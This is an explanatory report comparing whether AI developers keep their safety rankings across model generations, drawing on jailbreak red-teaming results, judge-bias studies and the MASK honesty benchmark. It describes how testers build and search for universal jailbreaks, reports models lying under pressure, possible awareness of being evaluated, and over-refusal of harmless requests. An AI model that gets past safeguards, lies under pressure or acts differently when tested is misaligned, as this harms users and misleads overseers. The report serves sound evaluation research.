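One pair of models in the study suggests that a developer's later training matters more than the underlying model. DeepSeek built its 32B distilled model by further training Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 32B. On OR-Bench, the Qwen model gave no unsafe answers to harmful prompts, while DeepSeek's version gave unsafe answers to 15.7% of them. Such a developer effect would last only as long as the developer kept training its models the same way.

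### Several models from the same developer

*Policy-Grounded Safety Evaluation of 20 Large Language Models* (Contreras, 2026) reports tests of commercial models run in May and June 2025. Contreras works at Aymara, the startup that makes the testing tool. The tool wrote 25 prompts for each of ten safety policies, such as a ban on helping with fraud, and judged whether each answer broke the policy. Contreras removed 24 prompts that the tool had scored inconsistently, then checked a sample of 226 answers by hand. The tool agreed with the human rater 93% of the time.

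Models from the same developer often scored close together:

| Developer | Models tested | Average scores |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Haiku 3.5, Claude Sonnet 4 | 86.2%, 86.0% |
| OpenAI | GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 Nano, GPT-4.1 Mini | 85.5%, 85.3%, 83.1% |
| Amazon | Nova Premier, Nova Lite, Nova Pro | 85.6%, 78.8%, 77.4% |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 78.5%, 75.5% |
| Mistral | Mistral Small, Mistral Large 2 | 70.3%, 69.7% |

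Most of these pairs are large and small versions from the same generation, so they show only that a developer's tiers can resemble each other, not that its successive models do. Anthropic's pair is the exception, because Haiku 3.5 belongs to an earlier generation than Sonnet 4 and came out about seven months before it. Their scores differ by only 0.2 points.

An analysis of variance found that the 20 models differed overall (F = 1.68, p = 0.04), but no single pair differed significantly. The lack of significant pairs is weak evidence that the models were similar, because the analysis treated differences between policies as noise, and those differences were large. Models averaged 96% on misinformation and 24% on privacy and impersonation. Every model faced the same ten policies, so this variation can be removed by combining the F values that Contreras reports for models and for policies. The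 resulting F for models is about 6.4, far beyond the threshold for significance at the 5% level. The models clearly differed, but the published pairwise comparison did not identify which ones.

### When a judge grades its own developer's models

HELM Safety, the open-model audit and Contreras's tool all use AI models to judge answers. If a judge scores its own developer's models too highly, it will do so in every edition, and that developer's rank will look steadier than it should.

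*Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (Afrasyab, 2026) found signs of such favouritism. The study took 50 medical conversations, deleted the second half of the user's last message in each, and checked whether four models noticed that information was missing or gave a confident answer anyway. One model each from OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google judged all 200 answers.

Afrasyab adjusted for how lenient each judge was overall, and judges still rated their own developer's model more favourably. For GPT-5.5 the advantage was about 10 percentage points, and removing the judge from its developer changed which model appeared safest. The p-value of 0.04 comes from comparing the real pairing of judges and models with the 23 other possible pairings. With only four judges, this is the lowest p-value the test can give.

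An advantage of that size could matter on HELM Safety, where one of the two judges is OpenAI's GPT-4o. If GPT-4o favoured OpenAI's models by 10 points, OpenAI's overall score would rise by only about 0.04, because the score also depends on the other judge and BBQ. That is still more than the 0.02 separating Alibaba Cloud, OpenAI and Anthropic at the top. However, the bias could be smaller or absent, because GPT-4o is much older than GPT-5.5 and is judging refusals rather than medical caution.

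The audit of open models contains a similar hint. Al Hasan and Biswas used one judge from the Llama family and one from the Qwen family. The two judges' scores had a correlation of 0.99 for over-refusal but only 0.36 for harmful compliance. On ToxiGen, the Llama judge rated Llama 3.1 8B's answers unsafe for 0.11% of harmful prompts, while the Qwen judge did so for 1.12%, about ten times as many.

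The Llama judge may have been right. One of the researchers reviewed 50 cases where the judges disagreed, and agreed with the Llama judge in 47 and the Qwen judge in 41. Those counts total more than 50, so the review must have used broader labels than those the judges disagreed on, and it doesn't show which judge is better at spotting unsafe answers. Human raters may also be stricter than either kind of judge. In the medical study, the stricter of two independent clinicians accepted 52% of a sample of answers, while the four AI judges accepted 66% to 84%.

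## Adversarial testing of misuse safeguards

A benchmark uses a fixed list of questions, but adversarial testers keep trying after a model refuses, as someone who wanted help with a crime would. They look for a jailbreak (any technique that gets past a model's safeguards) until they find one or run out of time. They report the share of attempts that succeeded, the hours an expert needed, or the money an attacker would have to spend. These results depend on the attacker's skill as well as on the model, so they are harder to compare from year to year than benchmark scores.

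Adversarial tests can separate models that respond similarly to direct requests. For its security leaderboard, FAR.AI collected 360 requests for help with weapons or cyberattacks. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) reports that every model refused nearly all of the chemical and explosives requests when testers asked directly. A benchmark of only those direct requests would have given the developers similar scores. But hundreds of different jailbreaks worked on two of the four leading models, while none worked on the other two.

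*A Safety Report on GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Qwen3-VL, Doubao 1.8* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) ran both kinds of test on the same five models. The table gives the share of safe answers to text prompts.

| Developer | Model | Fixed benchmarks | Under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-5.2 | 91.6% | 54.3% |
| Google | Gemini 3 Pro | 88.1% | 41.2% |
| ByteDance | Doubao 1.8 | 82.1% | 31.4% |
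| Alibaba | Qwen3-VL | 80.2% | 33.4% |
| xAI | Grok 4.1 Fast | 66.6% | 46.4% |

Every model lost at least 20 points under attack. Spearman's rho between the benchmark and attack rankings is only 0.30 (the squared rank differences add up to 14). Almost all of the disagreement comes from Grok, which ranked last on the benchmarks and second under attack. That second place is doubtful, because Ma and colleagues describe Grok in their commentary as last or near-last on every measure. If Grok came last under attack, rho would be 0.90. When the prompts included images, the five developers ranked in the same order on both kinds of test.

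### Expert hours

The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, tests models in partnership with the companies that make them. Its experts look for universal jailbreaks, which work across a range of harmful requests. The institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares two systems released six months apart. An expert broke the first in 10 minutes with an attack that was already public, which worked on 98% of requests for help with biological misuse. Breaking the second took more than seven hours and required a new attack, which worked on 89%. The institute has found a universal jailbreak in every system it has tested.

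The institute does not say who made either system, so the roughly fortyfold rise may not reflect one company's progress. The rise also depends on what other people had already discovered. If someone published a working attack on the second system, the next expert might need only minutes, even though the developer had changed nothing. Each figure comes from a single successful search, so the figures do not show how much the time would vary with another expert.

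Xander Davies, who works on jailbreaks at the institute, compared developers more directly in a talk, *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025). He said his team took about 30 minutes to break the latest models from some providers and about five hours to break those from others. But the team also took about five hours to break one model on biological misuse and only about 10 minutes on other harmful topics. The difference between topics within one model was therefore larger than the difference between providers, and a developer could lead a ranking on biology but do badly in one on fraud.

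Davies adds that his team has improved its attacks each time developers have improved their defences. An hour of expert work in 2025 is therefore a tougher test than it was in 2023. This makes it hard to say how much any developer has improved, but it doesn't affect comparisons between models that the same team attacked at the same time.

The AI Security Institute published its Frontier AI Trends report in December 2025. The institute's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025) calls the report the first public overview of two years of testing, and it seems to be the institute's latest overview of safeguards. The report doesn't name the companies, so outsiders can't use it to check whether any of them kept its rank.

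### A lasting trait or a spending decision?

Davies tested whether more capable models are more robust to attacks. He used results from a competition that the institute ran with Gray Swan, in which people tried to break models in many situations, and compared each model's robustness with its score on GPQA, a benchmark of difficult science questions. The R squared was 0.097 (a correlation of about 0.31), so GPQA scores accounted for just under 10% of the variation in robustness.

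Davies credits most of the improvement to targeted investment, such as extra training against attacks and separate programs that flag harmful conversations. The institute's report gives the same explanation and adds that companies also decide which of their systems get the most advanced safeguards.

The low R squared shows that capability is not the main cause, but it doesn't show that investment is. Some of the remaining 90% of the variation could be noise, or could come from people attacking some models harder than others. The institute has better grounds for its view than this one statistic, since it worked with several companies as they built their defences. But it gives no spending figures to compare with the hours, so readers have to rely on its judgment.

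If the institute is right, past investment would still help a developer's next model. A company can put the same filter in front of its new model, and the people who built the filter can adapt it. This would produce a developer effect even if nothing about the company were permanent.

Competitors can make the same investment, though. FAR.AI reports in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) that the strongest safeguards it tested took more than a year of steady investment, and that developers have described the methods publicly. A company at the bottom could therefore probably catch up within a few releases if it paid for the work. A leader that cut its safety budget would probably keep its place for a while, until attackers found ways around its old filters.

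A buyer would therefore benefit from asking whether the developer runs the same defences on its new model as on the last one. The answer could be more informative than last year's rank, especially for a cheaper model that the developer may have chosen to protect less.

### The price of a jailbreak

FAR.AI measures robustness in dollars. Its testers started with 67 building blocks, most adapted from public sources, and used software to combine them at random into 1,000 attacks. An experienced tester put together another 500 by hand. The team first tried each attack on a small sample of requests, then ran the successful ones on larger sets.

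An attack counted as a universal jailbreak if it worked on more than 75% of the requests in at least one of five areas: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber. The cost is the average amount an attacker would spend to find one such jailbreak by random search.

| Developer | Model | Found at random (of 1,000) | Found by expert (of 500) | Cost to find one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
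| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000 |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000 |
| Google DeepMind | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| xAI | Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |

The costs mostly reflect how often attacks work. About one random attack in 16 worked on Grok, so $58 per success comes to a little under $4 per attempt. About one in 56 worked on Gemini, at $5 per attempt. The difference between Grok's 63 successes and Gemini's 18 is very unlikely to be luck, and the two models rank in the same order on the expert's attacks. In cyber alone, Grok's cost per success was $24.

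For Anthropic and OpenAI, $14,000 is only a minimum that depends on how much testing FAR.AI did. If none of 1,000 random attacks works, the true success rate could still be as high as about 0.3%. With more attempts, FAR.AI would either have found a jailbreak or raised the minimum. The size of the hundredfold gap is therefore uncertain, and the test can't show which of the two leaders is safer.

FAR.AI also left out attacks that adapt to a model's answers, because they cost much more to run. Timm and colleagues note that such attacks can be particularly effective against the most robust models. Including them could place one of the two leaders above the other, or show that both are easier to break than the $14,000 figure suggests.

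The counts are probably too low. Timm and colleagues compared their automated judge with human labels on 600 answers and found that it missed 24% of the real successes. At that rate, an attack that worked on 90% of requests would score about 69% and fall below the 75% threshold. The judge was also an OpenAI model, so it could have been biased towards its own developer. But a modest bias could hardly explain the difference between hundreds of jailbreaks and none, and Anthropic's model also had none.

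Models from the same developer had similar results. Two weeks before the final round, FAR.AI had tested Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Grok 4.3. It found no universal jailbreaks for Claude Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.5, and none for their successors. Both Grok models were vulnerable, although the expert's attacks produced 10 universal jailbreaks in biology on Grok 4.3 and none on Grok 4.5. In the other four areas, Grok 4.5 did about as badly as Grok 4.3 or worse.

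These matches are only weak evidence that the differences between developers last. The changes from GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 and from Grok 4.3 to Grok 4.5 look like smaller updates rather than new generations. Anthropic and OpenAI may also have each used the same filters for their older and newer models, as Anthropic may have done in the biology tests described earlier. The comparison included only one Google model.

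FAR.AI's order matches the overall order that the Future of Life Institute's experts gave these four companies in July 2026, except that Anthropic and OpenAI tie. The experts used evidence only up to 3 June, before FAR.AI's main tests, so they did not simply copy its result. But with four companies, a random order would agree this well one time in 12.

### The same developers, one generation later

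Two studies each ran one set of tests on both older and newer models from several developers. *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (Ford, Van Doren and Dix, 2026) used 726 prompts, half of them with images, that 26 professional testers had written to get harmful answers. Human raters gave more than 82,000 ratings of how harmful the answers were, without knowing which model had produced each one.

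| Developer | Older model | Attack success rate | Newer model | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 9% | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 19% |
| OpenAI | GPT-4o | 19% | GPT-5 | 27% |
| Alibaba | Qwen VL Plus | 39% | Qwen Omni | 34% |
| Mistral | Pixtral 12B | 62% | Pixtral Large | 55% |

The four developers kept the same order even though their rates moved in different directions. The order was also the same for prompts with and without images. Rho is therefore 1, but four firms can be ranked in only 24 ways, so a perfect match would occur by chance about 4% of the time, or 8% if a perfect reversal also counts.

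The changes in rates are less certain than the order. Ford and colleagues had 17 raters in the first phase and 12 in the second, and the second group may have been stricter or more lenient than the first. The figures above come from the paper's results table, but the body of the paper gives lower rates for the older Claude and GPT models. The order is the same with either set of figures. Mistral's two models appear to be a small and a large version, and Alibaba's come from different product lines, so only Anthropic and OpenAI provide clear comparisons between generations.

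The second study, *aiXamine* (2026), averages three jailbreak tests into a score out of 100, where higher is safer. It includes two generations from three developers:

| Developer | Older model | Score | Newer model | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude 3.5 | 70.5 | Claude 4.5 | 98.5 |
| OpenAI | GPT-4o | 51.4 | GPT-5 | 90.2 |
| xAI | Grok 3 | 47.4 | Grok 4 | 73.2 |

The order again stayed the same, though with three developers this would happen by chance one time in six. The two studies also overlap, since both tested Anthropic and OpenAI models that appear to be the same or very similar. Anthropic was ahead of OpenAI in both generations in each study, but both companies' models got worse in Ford and colleagues' test and much better in *aiXamine*.

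The tests may have measured different things. In Ford and colleagues' study, the newer Claude and GPT models refused outright much less often, which gave raters more text to object to. In *aiXamine*, most of the improvement came from a test in which the attacker adapts to the model's answers, where Claude rose from 41 to 96 and GPT from 5 to 75. A model could plausibly become harder to break with a deliberate attack while giving fuller answers to borderline requests.

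The timing of the tests could have changed the developers' order in *aiXamine*. Grok 4 scored higher than Claude 3.5, so comparing xAI's new model with Anthropic's old one would have put xAI ahead of Anthropic.

The order of Google and xAI is less clear. In *aiXamine*, the later Grok 4.1 scored 78.1 and Gemini 3 scored 70.4. Ma and colleagues also ranked Grok 4.1 Fast ahead of Gemini 3 Pro when both were attacked with text prompts, but FAR.AI ranked Gemini 3.1 Pro ahead of Grok 4.5. The two companies may have swapped places, or the order may depend on the attacks used.

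Alibaba's position varies even more. It ranked third of four in Ford and colleagues' study and fourth of five in Ma and colleagues' text test, but two of its Qwen3.5 models scored above 99 in *aiXamine*, higher than Claude 4.5. Alibaba may have improved sharply with that generation. But the institute warns that safeguards on open-weight models are easy to remove, so even a high-scoring model has little protection against someone who downloads and modifies it.

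### Four generations of Gemma

With only two generations, it's hard to tell a trend from a single unusual model. *Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations* (Mitra, 2026) covers more generations from one developer. Gemma is Google's family of open-weight models, separate from its Gemini flagships. Mitra attacked each generation with a program that spent 200 rounds keeping the most successful attacks, varying them and trying again. He repeated the search three times per model.

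| Model | Size (parameters) | Attack success rate | Answers that were not refusals | Success rate without the search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 1 | 7 billion | 21.3% | 59.4% | 5.2% |
| Gemma 2 | 9 billion | 19.0% | 45.5% | 5.2% |
| Gemma 3 | 12 billion | 33.7% | 68.7% | 11.3% |
| Gemma 4 | 31 billion | 12.3% | 33.9% | 4.6% |

The first version of the study counted every answer that was not a refusal as a successful attack, and so reported that the attack success rate rose from 45.5% to 68.7% and then fell to 33.9%. In November 2026 Mitra revised the study to count only answers that an AI judge also labelled harmful. The revised rates are much lower, but the order of the four generations is the same.

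All three searches on Gemma 3 gave a higher rate than any search on Gemma 2 or Gemma 4. With only three searches per model, even complete separation has a p-value of 0.10, so Mitra doesn't claim statistical significance. The p-values of about 0.03 in the first version came from a programming error. The judge's labels are also uncertain, since a larger model agreed with only 74% of the harmful labels it checked. But Gemma 3 was also the most vulnerable when Mitra sent the original harmful requests without any search, which makes it more likely that Gemma 3 really was less safe than Gemma 2.

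Mitra suggests that Gemma 3's setback may have come from training it to handle images, which no earlier model in the family could do. Gemma 4 also handles images and was the safest of the four, so this training does not necessarily make a model less safe.

The four generations' rates have a standard deviation of about 9 points, compared with about 6 points between repeated searches on the same model. Differences between the models therefore probably account for a good part of the zigzag. The effect on Google's rank depends on how close its competitors' rates are. If one rival stayed at 15% and another at 25%, Google would be second with Gemma 2, third with Gemma 3 and first with Gemma 4. If the rivals stayed at 5% and 50%, it would be second every time.

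A developer can also rank first even as its results worsen, if its rivals' results worsen too. In Ford and colleagues' study, Anthropic's attack success rate doubled to 19%, but it still came first because OpenAI's rate rose from 19%. If OpenAI's rate had not changed, the two would have tied.

Averages can also hide large differences between topics in how much a model improves. Attacks involving cybercrime succeeded 83% of the time on Gemma 3 and 2% of the time on Gemma 4, while the success rate for misinformation fell only from 80% to 53%. A company that improved this unevenly could rise to the top of a ranking on cybercrime but stay near the bottom on misinformation.

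Mitra also found that attacks developed on one generation produced harmful answers from another only 1.4% to 7.9% of the time. On Gemma 3, attacks from other generations succeeded about 5% to 7% of the time, compared with 34% for attacks developed on Gemma 3 itself. A tester who only reused old attacks would have missed the setback. Ford and colleagues reused their prompts on the newer models, so they may have underestimated how vulnerable those models were. To compare generations fairly, a tester has to put the same effort into searching for new attacks on each model.

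### Strong models and easy prompts

An attack success rate depends on both how robust the model is and how hard the prompts are to resist. Item response theory, a method from educational testing, estimates the two separately. Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, applied it to models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, DeepSeek and xAI. Without the terms for language, their formula is

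probability of a safe answer = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

where θ is the model's robustness, b is the prompt's difficulty, and a is how sharply the prompt separates strong models from weak ones.

Suppose a = 1, and two models have robustness (θ) of 2 and 0. On an easy prompt (difficulty −2), they answer safely 98% and 88% of the time. On a harder prompt (difficulty 1), the figures are 73% and 27%. The gap grows from 10 points to 46 even though neither model has changed. A publisher who switched to harder prompts could therefore wrongly conclude that the weaker developer had fallen behind. Estimating θ avoids this, as long as enough prompts appear in both editions to link the two scales.

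Zhang and colleagues tested 61 configurations on 315 prompts in ten languages and collected ten answers to each prompt. Many of the configurations were the same model with different settings for how random its answers are. Estimates of θ from two halves of the data had a correlation of 0.995, so the estimates contained very little noise. Ranking the configurations by θ gave a similar but not identical order to ranking them by raw rates.

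Asking each question only once would have been much less reliable. The main pattern in the data explained 73% of the variation with ten answers per prompt, but only 24% with one. Many tests collect only one answer per prompt, so some of the rank changes in their results may be due to chance.

DeepSeek had the lowest raw failure rates of the five families in this study, at 2.9% to 3.0%, although its R1 model came near the bottom in *aiXamine*. Zhang and colleagues used a fixed set of prompts and did not adapt them to the models' answers, which may have suited DeepSeek better. Grok's rates ranged from 5.3% to 28.1% across configurations, so knowing the developer was little help in predicting how safe a particular configuration was. Grok's failure rate also differed by language, at 35.2% in English and 18.8% in Bengali.

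Zhang and colleagues also found that models that refuse one kind of harmful request generally refuse others. This seems to conflict with the institute's finding that it took five hours to get past safeguards for biology and 10 minutes for other topics. Both could be true if training makes a model refuse most harmful requests in much the same way, but the developer adds filters only for biology. A fixed set of prompts would mostly test the training, while an expert attacker would run into the filters.

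The same method could measure the developer effect directly if it put several generations from each developer on one scale. Zhang and colleagues' data cover too few models for that. The 61 configurations come from only 16 base models, and all four DeepSeek configurations appear to be one model at different settings.

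## Tests of honesty and factual reliability

A model can give a false answer even to a harmless request. It can mislead people in at least three ways, and a developer could fix one without fixing the others, but rankings often group all false answers together.

Suppose a shop's chatbot has instructions saying that a kettle has a one-year warranty. If the shop also tells it to close the sale no matter what, and it promises a customer two years, it is lying under pressure. If a customer asks about a toaster that the instructions don't cover, and the chatbot makes up a figure instead of saying it doesn't know, it is inventing a fact, which researchers call hallucination. If it tells a customer that the government has banned the kettle, because a website carried that rumour, it is repeating a false news claim.

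Testers detect lying by comparing a model's answers with and without pressure. They detect invention by asking hard questions and counting wrong answers separately from admissions of ignorance, or by asking for a summary of a document and looking for claims that aren't in it. To test reliability on news, they present an assistant with known false claims and count how often it repeats them.

### How MASK detects a lie

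*The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) uses 1,500 examples to test for lying under pressure. Each example concerns a checkable statement, such as the claim that the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5%.

The tester first asks the model about the statement in neutral terms. If the model gives the same answer three times and answers related questions consistently, Ren and colleagues treat that answer as its belief. The tester then applies pressure with a prompt in which a false answer would serve some goal. For instance, the prompt might ask the model to write a press release for an organization that wants poverty to look rare. Finally, another AI model works out which answer each response commits to, and a program compares the answer given under pressure with the belief, counting a mismatch as a lie. If the model dodges the question under pressure or has no consistent belief,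 the example counts as neither a lie nor an honest answer.

This comparison does not take factual accuracy into account. In the first round of tests, xAI's Grok 2 and Meta's Llama 3.1 405B had almost the same accuracy (about 72%), but Grok lied on 63.0% of the examples and Llama on 28.0%. According to a post about the test, also titled *The MASK Benchmark*, the test excludes hallucinations, factual mistakes, lies of omission, harmless social lies, and games like poker where players expect deception.

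The method seems to detect lies as intended. Ren and colleagues labelled 150 examples by hand and agreed with the automated result on 86.4% of them. They also asked GPT-4o afterwards, without the pressure, whether it had lied, and its replies matched the test's labels 83.6% of the time.

### Lying rates for successive flagships

The table shows the share of examples on which each model lied, so lower is better. The early figures come from Ren and colleagues, and the others come from the evidence the Future of Life Institute gave its expert panel.

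| Developer | Early 2025 | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4.5: 43.5% | GPT-5: 20.7% | GPT-5.5: 9.9% |
| Z.ai | – | GLM-4.6: 42.7% | GLM 5.1: 15.8% |
| Anthropic | Claude 3.7 Sonnet: 26.6% | Claude Sonnet 4.5: 3.9% | Claude Opus 4.7: 17.1% |
| DeepSeek | R1: 42.9% | R1: 42.7% | V4 Pro: 32.6% |
| Alibaba | Qwen 2.5 72B: 49.2% | Qwen3-Max: 49.7% | Qwen3.6 Max: 38.5% |
| xAI | Grok 2: 63.0% | Grok 4: 41.7% | Grok 4.3: 48.3% |
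| Google | Gemini 2.0 Flash: 48.4% | Gemini 2.5 Pro: 44.3% | Gemini 3.1 Pro: 53.8% |
| Mistral | – | – | Mistral Large 3: 58.6% |
| Meta | Llama 3.1 405B: 28.0% | Llama 4 Maverick: 50.3% | – |

The ranks of the developers that have both scores agree as follows:

| Models compared | Developers | Spearman's rho |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 and winter 2025 | 6 (without DeepSeek, whose model was the same) | 0.26 |
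| Winter 2025 and summer 2026 | 7 | 0.54 |
| Early 2025 and summer 2026 | 6 | 0.66 |

None of these values reaches even the one-sided threshold. The first figure is low mostly because Meta fell from second of the six to last. Without Meta, it would be 0.70.

Anthropic and OpenAI were the two most honest developers in winter 2025, and both were still in the top three in summer 2026. The order of the other five in winter 2025 barely predicted their order in summer 2026 (rho = 0.15). They were within 8 points of one another in winter 2025, so small changes could rearrange them. By summer 2026 they ranged from 15.8% to 53.8%, so the next change in their order would be more meaningful.

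The institute's experts have placed Google in the top three overall in every edition, but Gemini 3.1 Pro lied more often than any other summer 2026 model except Mistral's. Google's lying rate had also risen since early 2025, while OpenAI's had fallen by more than three quarters.

### How much of the movement is noise

Scale AI, a company that supplies data for training and testing models, helped build MASK and runs a leaderboard based on 500 examples that it keeps private. Several models have scores both there and in Ren and colleagues' paper, so we can estimate the reliability ceiling, which is unknown for most published rankings.

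| Model | Lying rate in the paper | Lying rate on the private examples |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 26.6% | 27.7% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 28.0% | 38.6% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 42.9% | 42.7% |
| GPT-4.5 | 43.5% | 43.1% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 44.9% | 48.1% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 48.4% | 50.9% |
| o3-mini (low effort) | 48.6% | 50.3% |

Only the last two swap places, so the rank correlation (rho) is 0.96. The ordinary correlation is 0.91. The true ceiling is probably a little lower, because the paper's 1,500 examples include the private ones. Still, noise of this size cannot explain most of the movement between generations.

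The ordinary correlation between developers' lying rates in winter 2025 and summer 2026 was 0.63. Dividing by 0.91 gives 0.69, so roughly two thirds of the real differences between models would have carried over. With only seven developers, though, the 95% interval for the 0.63 runs from about −0.2 to 0.9.

The comparison also helps show how much a possible change in the test would matter. The institute's winter figures for R1 and Llama 4 Maverick match the private leaderboard to the decimal, so at least some of the winter figures probably came from there. If the summer figures came from the public examples, the switch could have moved a single model's score by several points, as it did with Llama 3.1 405B, but it would not have changed the order much.

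To account for noise, a September 2025 version of Scale AI's *MASK* leaderboard ranks each model by how many others are clearly better, meaning that their 95% confidence intervals lie entirely above its own. Several models can therefore share first place. R1 ranked 30th in that version. In a later version, Scale Labs' *MASK*, R1 had the same score but ranked 34th because the company had added better models.

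Because asking once may miss some lies, Ren and colleagues sent each pressure prompt ten times and counted a model as lying on an example if it lied at least once. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's lying rate rose from 26.6% to 42.1%, and GPT-4o's from 44.5% to 63.0%. Across one large model from each of seven developers, the ranking on this stricter measure was close to the original ranking (rho = 0.89).

### Why some developers moved so far

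The lying rate of Anthropic's models rose by 13 points between winter 2025 and summer 2026, but the newer model, Opus 4.7, was from a higher tier than the earlier Sonnet. When Scale Labs tested both tiers from a single earlier generation with extended reasoning on, Claude Opus 4 lied on 12.1% of the examples and Claude Sonnet 4 on 4.7%. If the tiers still differed by that much, the tier difference accounts for more than half of the increase. Opus 4.7 might also lie more than Opus 4 if tested on the same examples, which would be a real setback.

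Z.ai's improvement from 42.7% to 15.8% calls for more caution. A model that refused every pressure prompt would have a lying rate of zero, and GLM 5.1 often refused even harmless requests on XSTest. Blank or cut-off answers would also lower the rate. Readers would need the share of examples on which GLM 5.1 told the truth under pressure to know whether it lied less because it was more honest or because it answered less often.

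Ren and colleagues published the share of explicitly honest answers for the early models, and it makes Meta's model look less honest. Llama 3.1 405B lied about as rarely as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but it was explicitly honest on only 21.6% of the examples, compared with Claude's 47.6%. On about half the examples, Llama dodged the question or had no consistent belief. Counting only the examples with a clear answer, Llama lied 56% of the time and Claude 36%. Llama still ranks second among the seven early flagships by this measure, and the full ranking changes by only two swaps between adjacent models.

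Developers can also change a model's honesty easily. When Ren and colleagues added an instruction to be honest and truthful, lying by two small Llama 2 models fell by about 9 and 12 points. A 9-point drop would have put Anthropic back ahead of OpenAI in summer 2026, though newer models may not respond as strongly. Across 27 models, Ren and colleagues found that those trained with more computing power were more accurate (rho = 0.87) but less honest (rho = −0.60). They conclude that a developer's design choices and later training matter more for honesty than scale. This suggests that a developer effect is likely while those choices stay the same, but that a developer that changes them can quickly lose its place in the rankings.

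The prompts could favour some developers. Their writers tested them on older models from Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta to find ones that made those models lie. Those four developers started at a disadvantage that should have faded with their newer models. Anthropic and OpenAI did improve by winter 2025, but Google improved by only 4 points and Meta got much worse, so the fading disadvantage can't be the main reason for the changes.

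Newer models may also recognize that they are being tested. Ren and colleagues avoided stock names like "John Doe" to make their prompts look real. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #66* reports that Anthropic's audit of Claude Opus 4.5 found signs of dishonesty and awareness of being evaluated. If some developers' models recognize tests more often than others, those developers could rank higher on MASK than their models' behaviour with real users would justify.

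### Two generations of open models

The open models in Ren and colleagues' paper allow a comparison at matched sizes, which removes the problem of tiers:

| Size (parameters) | Llama 2 | Llama 3.1 | Qwen 1.5 | Qwen 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7–8 billion | 21.5% | 23.5% | 35.1% | 39.0% |
| 70–72 billion | 26.7% | 43.5% | 47.8% | 49.2% |

Meta's models lied less than Alibaba's at both sizes and in both generations. Alibaba's lying rates barely changed between generations, which suggests a lasting tendency. Meta's rate changed little for the small model but rose by 17 points for the large one, and its lead over Alibaba at that size shrank from 21 points to 6.

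Part of Meta's early lead came from Llama 2 70B's lack of knowledge. It was accurate on only 40.6% of the examples, against 73.8% for Llama 3.1 70B, and under these rules a model with no consistent belief about a topic cannot lie about it. But even among the examples with a clear answer, the large Llama's share of lies rose from 49% to 62%, while Qwen's rose only from 66% to 68%.

### Reasoning models

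Many developers sell models that work through a problem at length before they answer, alongside models that answer at once. Scale Labs' leaderboard has both kinds from four developers in late 2024 and early 2025:

| Developer | Answers at once | Reasons first |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude 3.7 Sonnet: 27.7% | The same model with thinking: 17.9% |
| OpenAI | GPT-4.5: 43.1% | o1: 40.7% |
| Google | Gemini 2.0 Flash: 50.9% | Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking: 50.5% |
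| DeepSeek | V3 (March 2025): 55.5% | R1: 42.7% |

Anthropic's two models give the cleanest comparison because they differ only in reasoning, which reduced lying by about 10 points. Google's two models scored almost the same. DeepSeek ranks last among the models that answer immediately and third among those that reason first, ahead of Google.

The choice of reasoning model matters even more for OpenAI, which ranks second with o1 but last with o3-mini, a smaller model that lied on 53.2% of the examples at its highest effort setting. o3-mini lied slightly less at lower settings (50.3% at the lowest), but the difference is within the margin of error. Reasoning therefore does not reliably make a model more honest, and a ranking that mixes reasoning and non-reasoning models may partly reflect which kind each developer submitted.

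### Overconfidence and invented facts

People can cope with a model that is often wrong if it signals when its answers are uncertain. The safety index includes a measure of how well models do this, taken from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert-written questions. Testers have the model give a confidence level with each answer, then compare those levels with how often it is right. A model that gives 90% confidence but is right 30% of the time is overconfident by 60 points. The measure does not count invented facts directly, but a model that makes things up instead of signaling uncertainty should do badly on it.

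| Developer | Calibration error, winter 2025 | Calibration error, summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 64.1 | 28.1 |
| OpenAI | 50.0 | 41.9 |
| xAI | 56.4 | 42.5 |
| Google DeepMind | 72.0 | 50.3 |
| DeepSeek | 73.0 | 57.1 |
| Z.ai | 80.0 | 58.5 |
| Alibaba Cloud | 89.6 | 66.3 |

Every developer improved, and the bottom four kept the same order. Anthropic rose from third to first, and OpenAI and xAI each fell one place. The rank correlation (rho) is 0.89, above the two-sided significance threshold for seven developers.

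Differences in ability may partly explain this stability. Suppose a model reports 90% confidence in every answer. If it gets 20% of the questions right, its error is 70 points. If its successor reports the same confidence but gets 45% right, the error falls to 45 points. Developers that consistently build the strongest models would then keep their lead on this measure without working on honesty. The institute describes the Center for AI Safety benchmarks it uses as largely separate from general ability, but that is less plausible for this one than for MASK.

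Being well calibrated is also different from not lying. In summer 2026, Z.ai had the second-lowest lying rate of the seven developers but the second-worst calibration, while xAI ranked third on calibration and sixth on lying.

By contrast, truthfulness rankings in TrustLLM, the broad benchmark that also covers hallucination, nearly reversed between the two editions, with a rho of −0.73. Alibaba Cloud rose from last of the seven developers to second, while Google DeepMind fell from joint second place to last as its score dropped from 0.59 to 0.40.

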